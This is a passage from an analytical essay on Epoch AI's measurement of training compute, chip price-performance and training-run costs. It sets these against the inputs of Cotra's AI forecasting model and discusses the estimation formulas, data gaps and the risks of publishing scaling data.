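The founders' later recollections fit this. In AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), Sevilla traced Epoch to his frustration, as a doctoral student, that so little systematic work had followed OpenAI's 2018 analysis. On Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours*, Besiroglu recalled being dissatisfied both with academics, who were careful but studied narrow questions, and with big-picture thinkers, who lacked rigour and often argued by analogy with evolution or the human brain. He named nobody, and the description would fit many writers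 besides Cotra. Both men were speaking at least two years after the founding, when Epoch had its own identity, so their accounts are weaker evidence than the 2021 posts.

The volunteers' question overlapped with Cotra's model, which needs an estimate of algorithmic progress. But someone trying to fill in her inputs would be unlikely to start with parameter counts, because none of her three trends tracks model size. The grant is also weak evidence that her model prompted the project, because it came a year after the data collection began. OpenAI's analysis seems most likely to have prompted the spreadsheet. Cotra's model probably shaped the project from the summer of 2021 onwards by giving the data a clear use in forecasting.

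### Whether publishing the data could do harm

Two days after Epoch's announcement, a reader asked how Epoch decided what to study and how to present it. The reader wrote that good analysis of AI's future could be very valuable, but could also be counterproductive if it made many people more excited about scaling up models. The Economist had shown the group's compute data under the title "The blessings of scale". The reader did not claim that this article had done harm.

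Sevilla replied that any staff member could object to a planned publication. The staff would then discuss the objection and drop the publication if they concluded that the harm outweighed the benefit. If they could not agree, they would consult trusted partners. They also shared some unpublished work privately. When another reader asked how often this happened, he recalled three long discussions, none of which had led to a substantive change. On at least three other occasions, Epoch had dropped a project or cut information from an article for reasons such as not wanting to draw attention to a topic.

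He also defended openness in general, arguing that people worried about AI safety had become too reluctant to discuss such matters and would benefit from seeing the best available estimates. He thought talk about scaling was unlikely to make the major companies invest much more, because they already had huge incentives to do so. This answer is reasonable for the largest developers, which knew their own compute figures and could see one another's models. But the reader had asked about the effect on many people, and the answer is less convincing for investors, governments and smaller companies, which knew less.

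Sevilla conceded more on AXRP in 2024, agreeing that a better understanding of AI helps people to build it, but he said that companies already knew much of what Epoch published. He also said that Epoch might have an advantage over the companies in forecasting, because it looked at the whole field while they concentrated on their own work. If so, the companies could learn something from Epoch, although knowing a trend more accurately would not necessarily make anyone spend more on AI.

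By June 2025 Epoch no longer relied on the argument that its work had little effect. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla acknowledged that many of Epoch's projects may help to advance AI, and said that the staff disagreed about whether such advances would benefit society. Epoch itself was neutral, and would continue with projects that sped AI up or slowed it down, provided their main purpose was to improve public understanding.

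## Measuring training compute

Training compute is the total FLOP in a model's final training run. It is the product of two of Cotra's three trends, willingness to spend and price-performance, so a record of the largest runs can be used to check both together without knowing what developers paid. The main record is Epoch AI's database of AI models, which grew out of the volunteers' spreadsheet. By Epoch AI's count, it holds 3,731 models, 1,429 of which (38%) have a figure for training compute.

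### Two ways to estimate a run

If a developer publishes a model's training compute, Epoch's staff copy the number. Developers rarely publish it, so staff usually estimate it by one of the two methods OpenAI used in 2018.

The first method counts operations. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a typical parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains why: at each layer the computer calculates one set of gradients for the parameters and another for the layer's inputs, and each takes about as much work as the forward pass. Together that makes 6 FLOP per parameter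 per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Its training compute is therefore about 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

The formula holds for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, staff count only the parameters that are active on a given token. Convolutional networks, which reuse a few parameters across a whole image, need a separate formula. Epoch's guide gives the correct formula in a table but uses a wrong one in its worked example, and the database's current documentation repeats the error. In the example, which applies 5 × 5 pixel filters to a 400 × 400 pixel image, the error overstates the layer's operations 6,400-fold. An error that large would be obvious in the entry for any well-known model, so it has probably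 not affected the trends.

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. The *Estimation* section of Epoch AI's documentation estimates the training compute of Image GPT, an image generator that OpenAI trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days (one V100-day is one V100 chip running for a day). A V100 has a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and a day has 86,400 seconds. At 30% utilisation, the run took 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. OpenAI stated only the chip-days. Epoch's staff assumed the 30% utilisation, and they assumed 16-bit arithmetic because a large company had trained the model in 2020.

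The two methods agree closely for a well-documented model. Meta's Llama 2-70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta also reported using 1,720,320 A100 chip-hours, which gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% utilisation, about 8% less. When Epoch's researchers applied both methods to a few other models in 2022, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7.

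That comparison is only possible for models whose developers published a lot of detail, so it probably understates the error in the rest. Utilisation is the least reliable number. Epoch's documentation lists 30–50% for large runs, and individual reports range from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, but the database has such a figure for only 63 models. In a footnote to its 2022 summary, *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, Epoch AI says it often assumed 10% and guessed the chip from the year of publication. If one of these runs actually achieved 30%, its compute estimate is a third of what it should be. The same error in every entry would lower the trend line without changing its slope, but if Epoch assumed 10% mainly for older models, the line would be too steep.

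Epoch also counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Some of the measured growth therefore comes from developers switching to less precise arithmetic, for example from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which takes fewer computing resources per operation.

### Undisclosed runs and confidence labels

When a developer publishes neither a model's size nor its hardware, Epoch AI's staff can infer the training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, they fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models for which both are known. They then use the curves to estimate how much compute would have produced the undisclosed model's scores. To check the fit, they hold out some of the scores and see whether the estimate changes much. They also consider what is known about the developer's computing resources. To find models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, they searched Chinese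 leaderboards for models that outscored ones known to have used slightly less, such as Llama 3 70B. Image and video models have few standard benchmarks, so for those they used other evidence, such as which outputs people preferred.

These inferences assume that the undisclosed model turned compute into performance about as efficiently as the reference models. Epoch reduces the risk of error by choosing reference models of similar efficiency, but a developer with unusually good methods will still appear to have used more compute than it did. This error matters for Cotra's formula because estimating compute from benchmark scores can misclassify an algorithmic gain as physical compute. Epoch tells users to leave such estimates out of any study of how benchmarks depend on compute, and anyone who divides progress between compute and algorithms should also exclude them.

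Each entry has a confidence label, which since 2024 has stood for a 90% interval:

| Label | Range | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within a factor of 3 | the developer reported everything, or staff had to assume only the utilisation |
| Likely | within a factor of 10 | the number format is unknown as well |
| Speculative | within a factor of 31 | staff inferred the training time and hardware from indirect evidence |

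GPT-4 is in the last group. OpenAI did not publish its training compute, and Epoch's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. Taken literally, the label means the true figure could be anywhere from about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, twice GPT-3's compute, to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Which models count as notable or frontier

The database accepts any machine learning model that somebody actually trained and documented reliably. Most trends use a smaller set, the notable models. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it meets at least one of these conditions:

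- It has over 5,000 citations.
- Its training cost over $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far if that is higher.
- It has over a million monthly users.
- It was the best model of its time at a task of genuine interest.
- It has comparable historical significance, or staff judge it equally notable for some other reason.

About 30% of the models qualify. The sample has changed in several ways since 2022, including the citation threshold, which used to be 1,000. Coverage is also uneven. In June 2026 the database had 1,801 language models from 2018 onwards but only 215 models of any kind from before 2010.

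The database's field definitions define a frontier model as one that was in the top five by training compute when it was released, whereas Epoch AI's *Overview* of the same database uses the top ten. This discrepancy makes little difference, although an earlier change of definition had a large effect.

### Three eras

For *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected data on 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. They left out a few that used unusually little compute for their time, most of them from new domains such as poker and hide-and-seek. They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training compute. To calculate uncertainty ranges, they resampled the data 1,000 times and multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between a half and two.

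| Period | Models | Number | Doubling time (95% range) | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | all | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0–29.3) | 1.5× |
| 2010–2022 | regular scale | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3–9.0) | 4.3× |
| September 2015–2022 | large scale | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7–17.1) | 2.3× |

The first break, around 2010, is the start of deep learning. Its exact date is arguable, because researchers had trained networks on GPUs, and built some as large as AlexNet, before AlexNet appeared in 2012. The choice of date hardly affects the doubling time for all models, which is 5.6 months measured from 2010 and 5.7 months measured from 2012.

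The second break is more doubtful. Starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, large companies trained models with roughly a hundred times as much compute as others from the same year. Sevilla and his colleagues treated these models as a separate trend but said they were not confident in the distinction. They first picked out the large-scale models by eye and then found a statistical threshold that selected the same ones, so the threshold is not independent evidence that a separate group exists.

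Treating large-scale models as a separate group does help to explain why they found a doubling time of about six months where OpenAI had found 3.4 months. OpenAI fitted a single line that began with ordinary models and ended with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which belong to the large-scale group, so its slope includes a one-off jump. A rough calculation shows that the jump is big enough to explain the difference. OpenAI found roughly 18 doublings over 62 months. A hundredfold jump accounts for 6.6 of them, which leaves about 11.5, or one every 5.4 months. The jump also explains why another analyst, Alex Lyzhov, found that growth had almost stopped after 2018. He started from AlphaGo Zero, and GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute nearly three years later.

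When Sevilla and colleagues looked at fields separately, they found doubling times close to the six-month figure in every field except games, which showed no consistent trend. Compute doubled every 6.0 months in vision, 4.8 months in language and 6.8 months in a mixed group of smaller fields.

Cotra's model concerns the best-funded project, so the ten-month doubling time of the large-scale models was closer to what she needed. That estimate came from only 16 systems, though, and Sevilla and colleagues thought the slower growth might be noise. The alternative was to look only at models that set a new record for training compute. The compute of these models doubled about every 7.5 months after 2015, or more slowly if two AlphaGo systems are included. The researchers advised against relying on record-setting models because a few outliers dominate the trend.

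Epoch's summary of the paper also says that training compute had grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010. The fitted trend gives a factor of about 50 million from 2010 to 2022. The larger number seems to come from comparing a small model from 2010 with the largest model from 2022.

### The 2024 update and the present figure

By May 2024 the number of estimates for notable models since 2010 had risen from 98 to 333. Epoch AI refitted the trend and recommended summarising it as growth of 4–5× a year, though the individual results span a wider range.

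| Models counted | Period | Growth per year (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1× (3.7–4.6) |
| All notable models | February 2022–May 2024 | 4.4× (1.5–11.8) |
| Top 10 at release | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3× (4.9–5.7) |
| Top 10, without two AlphaGo systems | about 2018–May 2024 | 4.2× (3.6–4.9) |
| Top 10, with them | about 2018–May 2024 | 3.3× (2.8–4.1) |
| Notable language models | June 2017–May 2024 | 9.5× (7.4–12.2) |
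| Top 10 language models | mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0× (3.1–7.3) |

Language models grew fast mostly because they were catching up. They started small, reached the size of the largest models in other fields around 2020, at about the time of GPT-3, and then grew at the same rate as the rest of the frontier.

Growth in training compute slowed across the frontier as a whole in about 2018. Epoch's researchers suggested, without much confidence, that developers had until then used only a small part of the computing power available to them. Training runs far beyond 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build.

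The size of the top group has little effect on the estimated growth rate since 2010, which is between 5.15× and 5.44× a year for every choice from the top five to the top twenty. The rule for choosing the group matters much more. Applying the 2022 definition of a large-scale model to the same 2024 data gives 3.7× a year instead of 5.3×. Over a decade, a rate of 5.3× produces about 36 times as much growth as a rate of 3.7×.

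To test the 4–5× figure, the researchers projected forward from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. Growth of 4× a year would give 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra, and growth of 5× would give 8 × 10²⁵. They estimated that Gemini Ultra used 5 × 10²⁵. This shows consistency rather than a successful forecast, because Gemini Ultra was among the models they had used to find the growth rate. With only the data available before GPT-3, they would have had to choose between growth of about 3× and 7× a year, and the resulting projections for December 2023 differ about twentyfold.

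Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4× to 6×. At 5× a year, compute doubles every 5.2 months. This rate is at the upper end of the 2024 range. The fitted line for the top five has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020.

As of late 2026, the largest training run with a compute estimate from Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its predecessor Grok 3, from February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI put above 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 used roughly 1,700 times as much compute as GPT-3, or 4.3× more per year between the two releases. If the trend had continued at 5× a year after Grok 4, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

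### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, using faster ones or running them for longer. In the trends Epoch AI fitted for frontier models since 2018, the number of chips grew 1.69× a year, training time 1.53× and the speed of each chip 1.41×. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth in compute, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest.

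The three rates multiply to about 3.6× a year, less than the 4.2× the researchers measured directly. They attribute the difference to missing data, since many models lack at least one of the three numbers. For models with all three, the product grew 4.3× a year. Rising utilisation may also contribute a little. It grew about 1.1× a year in the 22 models with a figure, too few for the researchers to include it.

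Longer training runs cannot keep contributing as much to compute growth. In a separate analysis of 38 frontier language models released after 2020, Epoch AI found that training time had grown 1.4× a year. Epoch AI argues that running for more than about nine months is a mistake, because a developer who starts training commits to the chips and methods available at the time, while a rival who starts later gets better ones.

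The limit follows from a short calculation. Suppose a developer wants to release a model on a fixed date and can choose how long before then to start. A run of L years performs an amount of computation proportional to L. But if hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, starting L years early reduces the value of that computation by a factor of e^(−gL). The developer therefore wants the largest value of

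L × e^(−gL)

which occurs at L = 1/g. Epoch takes algorithms to improve 3× a year and hardware price-performance 1.35×. Then g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best length is 0.72 years, or 8.6 months.

On the 1.4× trend, frontier runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. If training time then stopped growing and other sources of growth stayed the same, growth in training compute would fall from 5× a year to about 3.6×. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

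The limit depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, the least certain number in the calculation. Epoch's range is 2× to 6× a year, which gives a best length of about 12 months at the low end and 6 months at the high end. The argument also assumes that a developer cannot improve a run that has already started. Epoch's researchers think developers can add new chips partway through, so they left growing budgets out of the main calculation. A developer who could also change the training method partway through would lose less by starting early.

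### What developers stopped publishing

The gap after Grok 4 exists mainly because developers have not disclosed their compute. Epoch repeated Heim's request for compute figures in an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, summarised in Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute*, but the largest developers have disclosed less since GPT-4. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) examined the chart of training compute that Our World in Data, a statistics website, draws from Epoch's data. Half the models had no estimate, almost every leading model of the past year lacked even a rough one, and no developer of a leading model had reported its compute directly. Ritchie points out that the companies already calculate these numbers for regulators and could publish them the same day.

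Random errors in single entries matter little to a trend that covers four orders of magnitude, but a bias that grows with time matters more. If the newest estimates were ten times too high and the bias had built up steadily over six years, the true growth rate would be 3.4× a year instead of 5×. Estimates from benchmark scores could produce such a bias if the leading developers' methods improved faster than those of the companies that publish their compute. Missing entries could instead make the measured growth rate too low, because the runs that nobody can estimate may include the largest.

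In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that outsiders often overestimate the compute behind its models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many took far less. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on LessWrong. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" allows for exceptions, and that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

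These Claude models used less compute than Grok 3 had in early 2025, and at most a fiftieth of what a 5× trend from Grok 4 gives for the end of 2026. This is consistent with the trend, which describes only the largest runs and would exclude these models. But it shows that a model can be among the most capable of its year without being among the largest. A method that infers compute from benchmark scores would probably have overestimated the compute used to train these models.

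Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish a different measure, pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released Anthropic's record two weeks after OpenAI's chief scientist released OpenAI's. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does so. Loss cannot stand in for compute because it falls with better methods as well as with more computation. It is also unaffected by anything that happens after pretraining.

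### Whether the final run is still the right unit

Epoch counts only the final training run, originally because papers seldom reported how much compute had gone into earlier versions and failed attempts. This simplification was acceptable in 2022, when a developer's main model usually came from one large pretraining run. Three developments have since made it fit less well.

The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token does not work well for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Generating the attempts takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and the developer may discard many of them. An outsider would need to know how many attempts the model made, which few developers disclose. The documentation is also unclear about later stages of training. One page defines training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning, while another puts fine-tuning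 in a separate column.

In 2024, Epoch's researchers left AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master out of their preferred frontier trend, partly because their developers had trained them with intensive reinforcement learning and used most of the compute to generate data from simulated games. This was reasonable when the two systems were unusual. Now that developers of language models also rely on reinforcement learning and synthetic data (text written by other models), the same criteria would exclude some of the models that the trend is meant to describe. Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute, and whether to count that compute as part of the final training run is a matter of definition.

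A second complication is that a company's newest model may not be the one that used the most training compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less than the earlier GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was under pressure to release a model quickly and had found that additional reinforcement learning and other post-training greatly improved a smaller model. Doing the same with a larger model would have required more testing and high-quality data than OpenAI had time for. Epoch expected the drop in compute to be temporary.

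The third omission is compute used for experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how developers use a large amount of compute to find out which training methods work before they commit to an expensive run. The article mentions a suspicion that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller rival models because xAI lacked the algorithmic improvements behind them. If this is right, those rivals were good partly because of experiments whose compute no entry in the database includes.

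Data on the compute used for experiments is only starting to appear. Epoch AI compared final training runs with all research and development compute at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, using documents the companies filed before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. In theory, a company that follows the leaders needs fewer experiments and can put more of its compute into final runs. MiniMax fitted this pattern but Z.ai did not, and Epoch AI drew no conclusion because the comparison covered only three companies. In September 2026 Anthropic published its own breakdown in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The same month, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimated how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and serving users.

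The final run is still the right unit for Cotra's formula, provided that it includes reinforcement learning, because her requirement R is the compute of a final run. She allowed separately for the cost of the rest of the project, and her model accounts for experiments through the algorithmic gain they produce. The series is a worse guide to the total compute used in AI development, and growth in final-run compute no longer tracks growth in a developer's effort as closely as it did in 2020.

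### Measured growth and Cotra's inputs

Cotra's figures for spending and price-performance together imply a path for training compute.

| | Implied by Cotra's inputs | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run in 2020 | 10²³ FLOP | 3 × 10²³ (GPT-3) |
| Largest run in 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) |
| Growth per year, 2020–2025 | 5.2× | 5× (4–6×) |
| Growth per year after 2025 | 1.9× | no reliable estimate yet |

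The measured runs match her path closely for the first five years. Both are larger than the path implies, but by no more than the error of a good estimate. In 2022, the latest measured growth rate for large-scale models was 2.3× a year. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at that rate gives only about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025, a much worse forecast than her path gives.

Cotra's forecast and the 5× trend diverge after 2025. Cotra expected the rapid rise in spending to end once a run cost $1 billion, so her inputs imply about 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest run at the end of 2026, compared with 5 × 10²⁷ on the 5× trend. By 2030 the gap would be more than a hundredfold. The existing data are not yet enough to tell which path developers are on, because a fivefold difference is smaller than the error in many of Epoch's estimates and developers have not disclosed the runs that would settle the question.

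The close match up to 2025 also does not show that each of Cotra's two inputs, FLOP per dollar and spending, was right. If she set FLOP per dollar too low, as she had concluded by 2022, and spending too high, the errors would cancel when the two are multiplied.

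## Measuring the price of computation and spending on it

Researchers have to measure price and spending separately to find out whether Cotra's errors cancelled out. Both quantities can reasonably be defined in more than one way, and much of the disagreement between published trends comes from differences in definition.

### What a price trend depends on

A chip's speed depends on the number format it uses. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 15 times as many operations a second in its fastest 16-bit mode as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and about 30 times as many on 8-bit integers, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). A study that changes format partway through its record will therefore show a sudden improvement, while one that uses only 32-bit figures will miss the gain developers made by switching formats. Our World in Data's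 *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses only 32-bit figures and notes that modern training may run faster than its chart suggests.

The price is just as ambiguous, because a buyer can pay for a bare chip, a server or a whole cluster. In one of its price series, Epoch AI divided the cost of an eight-GPU server by eight, so the price per GPU includes a share of the server's other hardware. A developer who rents also pays the owner's profit, and rents rise and fall with demand. The price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), although newer chips offered more computation for their purchase price.

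Most series also use the manufacturer's stated peak speed, while training runs reach about 20% to 70% of it. As with AI Impacts' prices, this distorts the trend only if that share changes over time.

The last choice is which chips to count. Counting every model once gives an obscure gaming card the same weight as a chip that fills data centres. The alternatives are to count only the best chip on sale, which shows what a buyer could get, or to weight chips by sales, which shows what buyers chose. These two measures can differ widely. In the last quarter of 2024, by Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on Nvidia's new GB200 bought nearly twice as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100, yet buyers spent two and a half times as much on H100s and the closely related H200s as on GB200s.

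### Price-performance at 32 bits

Epoch AI's first study, in 2022, counted each GPU once, using its purchase price and peak 32-bit speed. Epoch merged two existing datasets, removed duplicates and dropped GPUs from before 2006, which could not yet do general-purpose computing and rarely had a reliable speed on record. That left 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021. The 2023 study compared 47 chips that researchers had used for notable machine learning work, including Google's TPUs, with a large set of general GPUs.

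| Study | Chips | Number with prices | Doubling time of price-performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | all GPUs | 470 | 2.46 years (2.24–2.72) |
| 2022 | GPUs used in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 years (1.54–3.13) |
| 2022 | best value in each month | 57 | 2.95 years (2.54–3.52) |
| 2022 | all GPUs with a 16-bit speed | 91 | 2.30 years (1.69–3.62) |
| 2023 | chips used in machine learning | 33 | 2.1 years (1.6–2.9) |

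The ranges are 95% intervals for 2022 and 90% for 2023. The main result almost exactly matches the 2.5 years Cotra chose by judgement, and the improvement it implies is about twice as fast as the one AI Impacts found for single-precision GPU prices. The researchers also found errors in Median Group's earlier estimate, which the group then corrected. They list that group's doubling time as 1.5 years, whereas Barnett had cited 3.5 years in arguing that Cotra was too optimistic.

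Chips used in machine learning seem to have improved faster than other chips, but the intervals overlap. Epoch AI suspected that laboratories had begun to buy better GPUs, which would steepen the trend even if the hardware on sale had not changed. It considered a doubling time of two years too short.

For its 2023 study, Epoch AI followed Cotra's report in spreading each chip's release price over two years of use. Google has never sold some of its chips, so for those the researchers took the cloud rental price and subtracted an assumed 40% profit. They also found that chips' memory capacity and the rate at which memory delivers data each doubled only about every four years, while 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years. A chip cannot reach its peak speed while it waits for data, so a series of peak speeds may overstate the improvement in large training runs.

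### Shorter numbers and tensor cores

The more important finding of 2023 was that a series tracking only 32-bit arithmetic leaves out a large gain. Since about 2016, chip designers have added support for shorter numbers and dedicated circuits for multiplying matrices, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. On the average chip that has them, 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores is about 8 times as fast as 32-bit arithmetic without them, and 8-bit integer arithmetic is about 13 times as fast. Epoch AI equates such speedups with three to nine years of ordinary progress.

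The 2022 study had checked 16-bit speeds and seen nothing unusual, because it compared the slopes of two trend lines, which are similar. The gain comes when a developer moves from one line to the other. Changing the number format can also change which chip is the best value. In 32-bit arithmetic, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card, offered the best value of any chip in the 2023 data, but with 4-bit integers Nvidia's RTX 4090 delivered about ten times as much computation per dollar.

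A single eightfold jump in price-performance has a large effect on a ten-year trend. At a doubling time of 2.1 years, price-performance rises 27-fold in a decade. The jump increases that to about 217-fold, equivalent to a doubling every 1.3 years.

This changed the mind of Marius Hobbhahn, one of Epoch's founders and a co-author of the 2023 study. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he had examined Cotra's model and found many reasons to expect TAI sooner, but only one to expect it later: GPU price-performance would improve more slowly in future. In December 2023 he added a note that he had probably been wrong. His argument had relied on 32-bit speeds, but he wrote that hardware had improved faster than Moore's law when measured with the formats and tensor cores that developers actually use.

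The withdrawal is sound as a correction to the historical record, but it has less bearing on the future, which his argument was about. Developers can move from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers only once. They can then move to 8 bits and perhaps 4, but after that they have few bits left to remove. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) makes this objection to "Huang's law", the claim by Nvidia's chief executive that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years. Such figures mix formats from 16 bits down to 4, which the study finds nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

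Cotra's forecast was less exposed to the problem than the 32-bit studies. According to Hadshar's summary, she expected faster progress than in the 2010s partly because chips specialised for deep learning would bring a one-off gain over five to ten years. Her starting level also seems to include the 16-bit speed of tensor cores already. A V100 with a peak 16-bit speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, running at one-third utilisation and costing a dollar an hour, performs 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, close to her figure of 10¹⁷. Adding the gain from moving from 32 bits to 16 to her growth rate would therefore count it twice.

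### Cotra's corrected starting point

Cotra's correction of 2022, which raised her starting value nearly tenfold, is the product of three factors. She left her growth rate alone.

| Assumption | In 2020 | In 2022 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | V100 | A100, two to three times as powerful | 2.5 |
| Price | public rental price | large companies pay two to three times less | 2.5 |
| Utilisation | about a third | about a half | 1.5 |

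The product is 9.4, which raises the 2020 value from 10¹⁷ to 9.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Two doublings by 2025 bring it to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, Hadshar's revised figure for that year.

None of these factors required a new study of trends. The chip and the discount were facts about 2020 that someone who bought hardware in bulk could have told her. The correction also multiplies three rough numbers, and it could be anywhere from 6 to 13.5 given her own ranges for the chip and the discount.

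### The price trend since 2023

Epoch's current series replaces the count of chip models with a count of dollars. For each quarter since the start of 2023, Epoch AI estimates how many units of 24 AI chips their makers sold and calculates

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

The sums include every chip, so a chip's influence depends on how much buyers spent on it. Performance is peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. If a chip doubles its speed only by halving the bits per number, its measured performance stays the same, so the series excludes the gains that distorted earlier comparisons.

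By this measure, the average dollar bought 49% more performance each year between early 2023 and the end of 2025, after inflation, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. If the rate held for a decade, performance per dollar would grow 54-fold, compared with 16-fold at Cotra's rate.

Growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose at only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went to H100s, and then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. By the last quarter of 2025, Blackwell chips accounted for nearly four-fifths of the spending. Some of the unevenness comes from the method. Epoch gives most chips one price for the entire time they are on sale, so the average can move only when buyers switch chips, and price cuts on older models don't appear. Because the three years of data include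 only one change of generation, the fitted rate depends a good deal on where the series begins and ends. Calculating growth from the first and last quarters alone gives about 40% a year.

Epoch AI's figures for individual chips cover a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100 of 2016, which also works out at a doubling every 1.7 years. But most of that gain came by 2020, when the A100 offered about ten times the P100's performance per dollar, largely because Nvidia had added tensor cores. From the A100 to the GB300, performance per dollar rose less than fourfold in five years, or about 30% a year, almost exactly the rate Cotra assumed. The 49% figure therefore describes recent purchases well, but is weak evidence that the underlying rate has risen.

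The way Epoch prices in-house chips adds another uncertainty. Google and Amazon design chips for their own use, and Epoch prices these at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, whereas the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's large profit. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e had 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at the end of 2025. A shift of spending towards in-house chips would therefore raise the performance-per-dollar series even if no chip improved, although the saving is real for Google.

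### What a training run costs

Developers seldom say what a training run cost, so researchers estimate it from the hardware. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI made the first large attempt in *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023). He divided the training compute of 124 systems from 2009 to 2022 by the amount of computation a dollar bought at the time, and found that costs had roughly tripled each year. For the 25 large-scale systems alone, costs grew only about 1.6× a year, with a wide margin of error. Cottier warned that the true cost of any one system could be several times larger or smaller than his estimate.

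His second attempt used the prices of the actual chips. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, studied 41 models that had been among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, between late 2015 and the end of 2023. A developer keeps its chips after a run, so the researchers charged the run only for the value the chips lost while it lasted. They assumed that chips lose value at the rate at which new hardware improves, which they took to be 0.14 orders of magnitude a year:

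chip cost of a run ≈ value of one chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

A year's use of a chip costs about a third of its value, since 0.14 × ln 10 is about 0.32. The value includes the server, which adds about 64% to the price of a bare chip, and the network between servers, which adds a further 23%. After electricity was added, the chips themselves made up an average of 44% of the total cost, the rest of the servers 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%.

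The cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0× to 2.9×. Using cloud rental prices instead roughly doubled the estimated costs but barely changed their growth rate, which was 2.5× a year. Growth was about 3× a year without the models trained on TPUs, whose costs the researchers had to infer from comparable GPUs.

The spending estimates also depend on the price studies, because their depreciation rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year comes from the 32-bit trend in Epoch's 2023 study. If hardware instead improves 49% a year, or 0.17 orders of magnitude, new chips lose value about a quarter faster, and a training run that starts on them costs about a quarter more.

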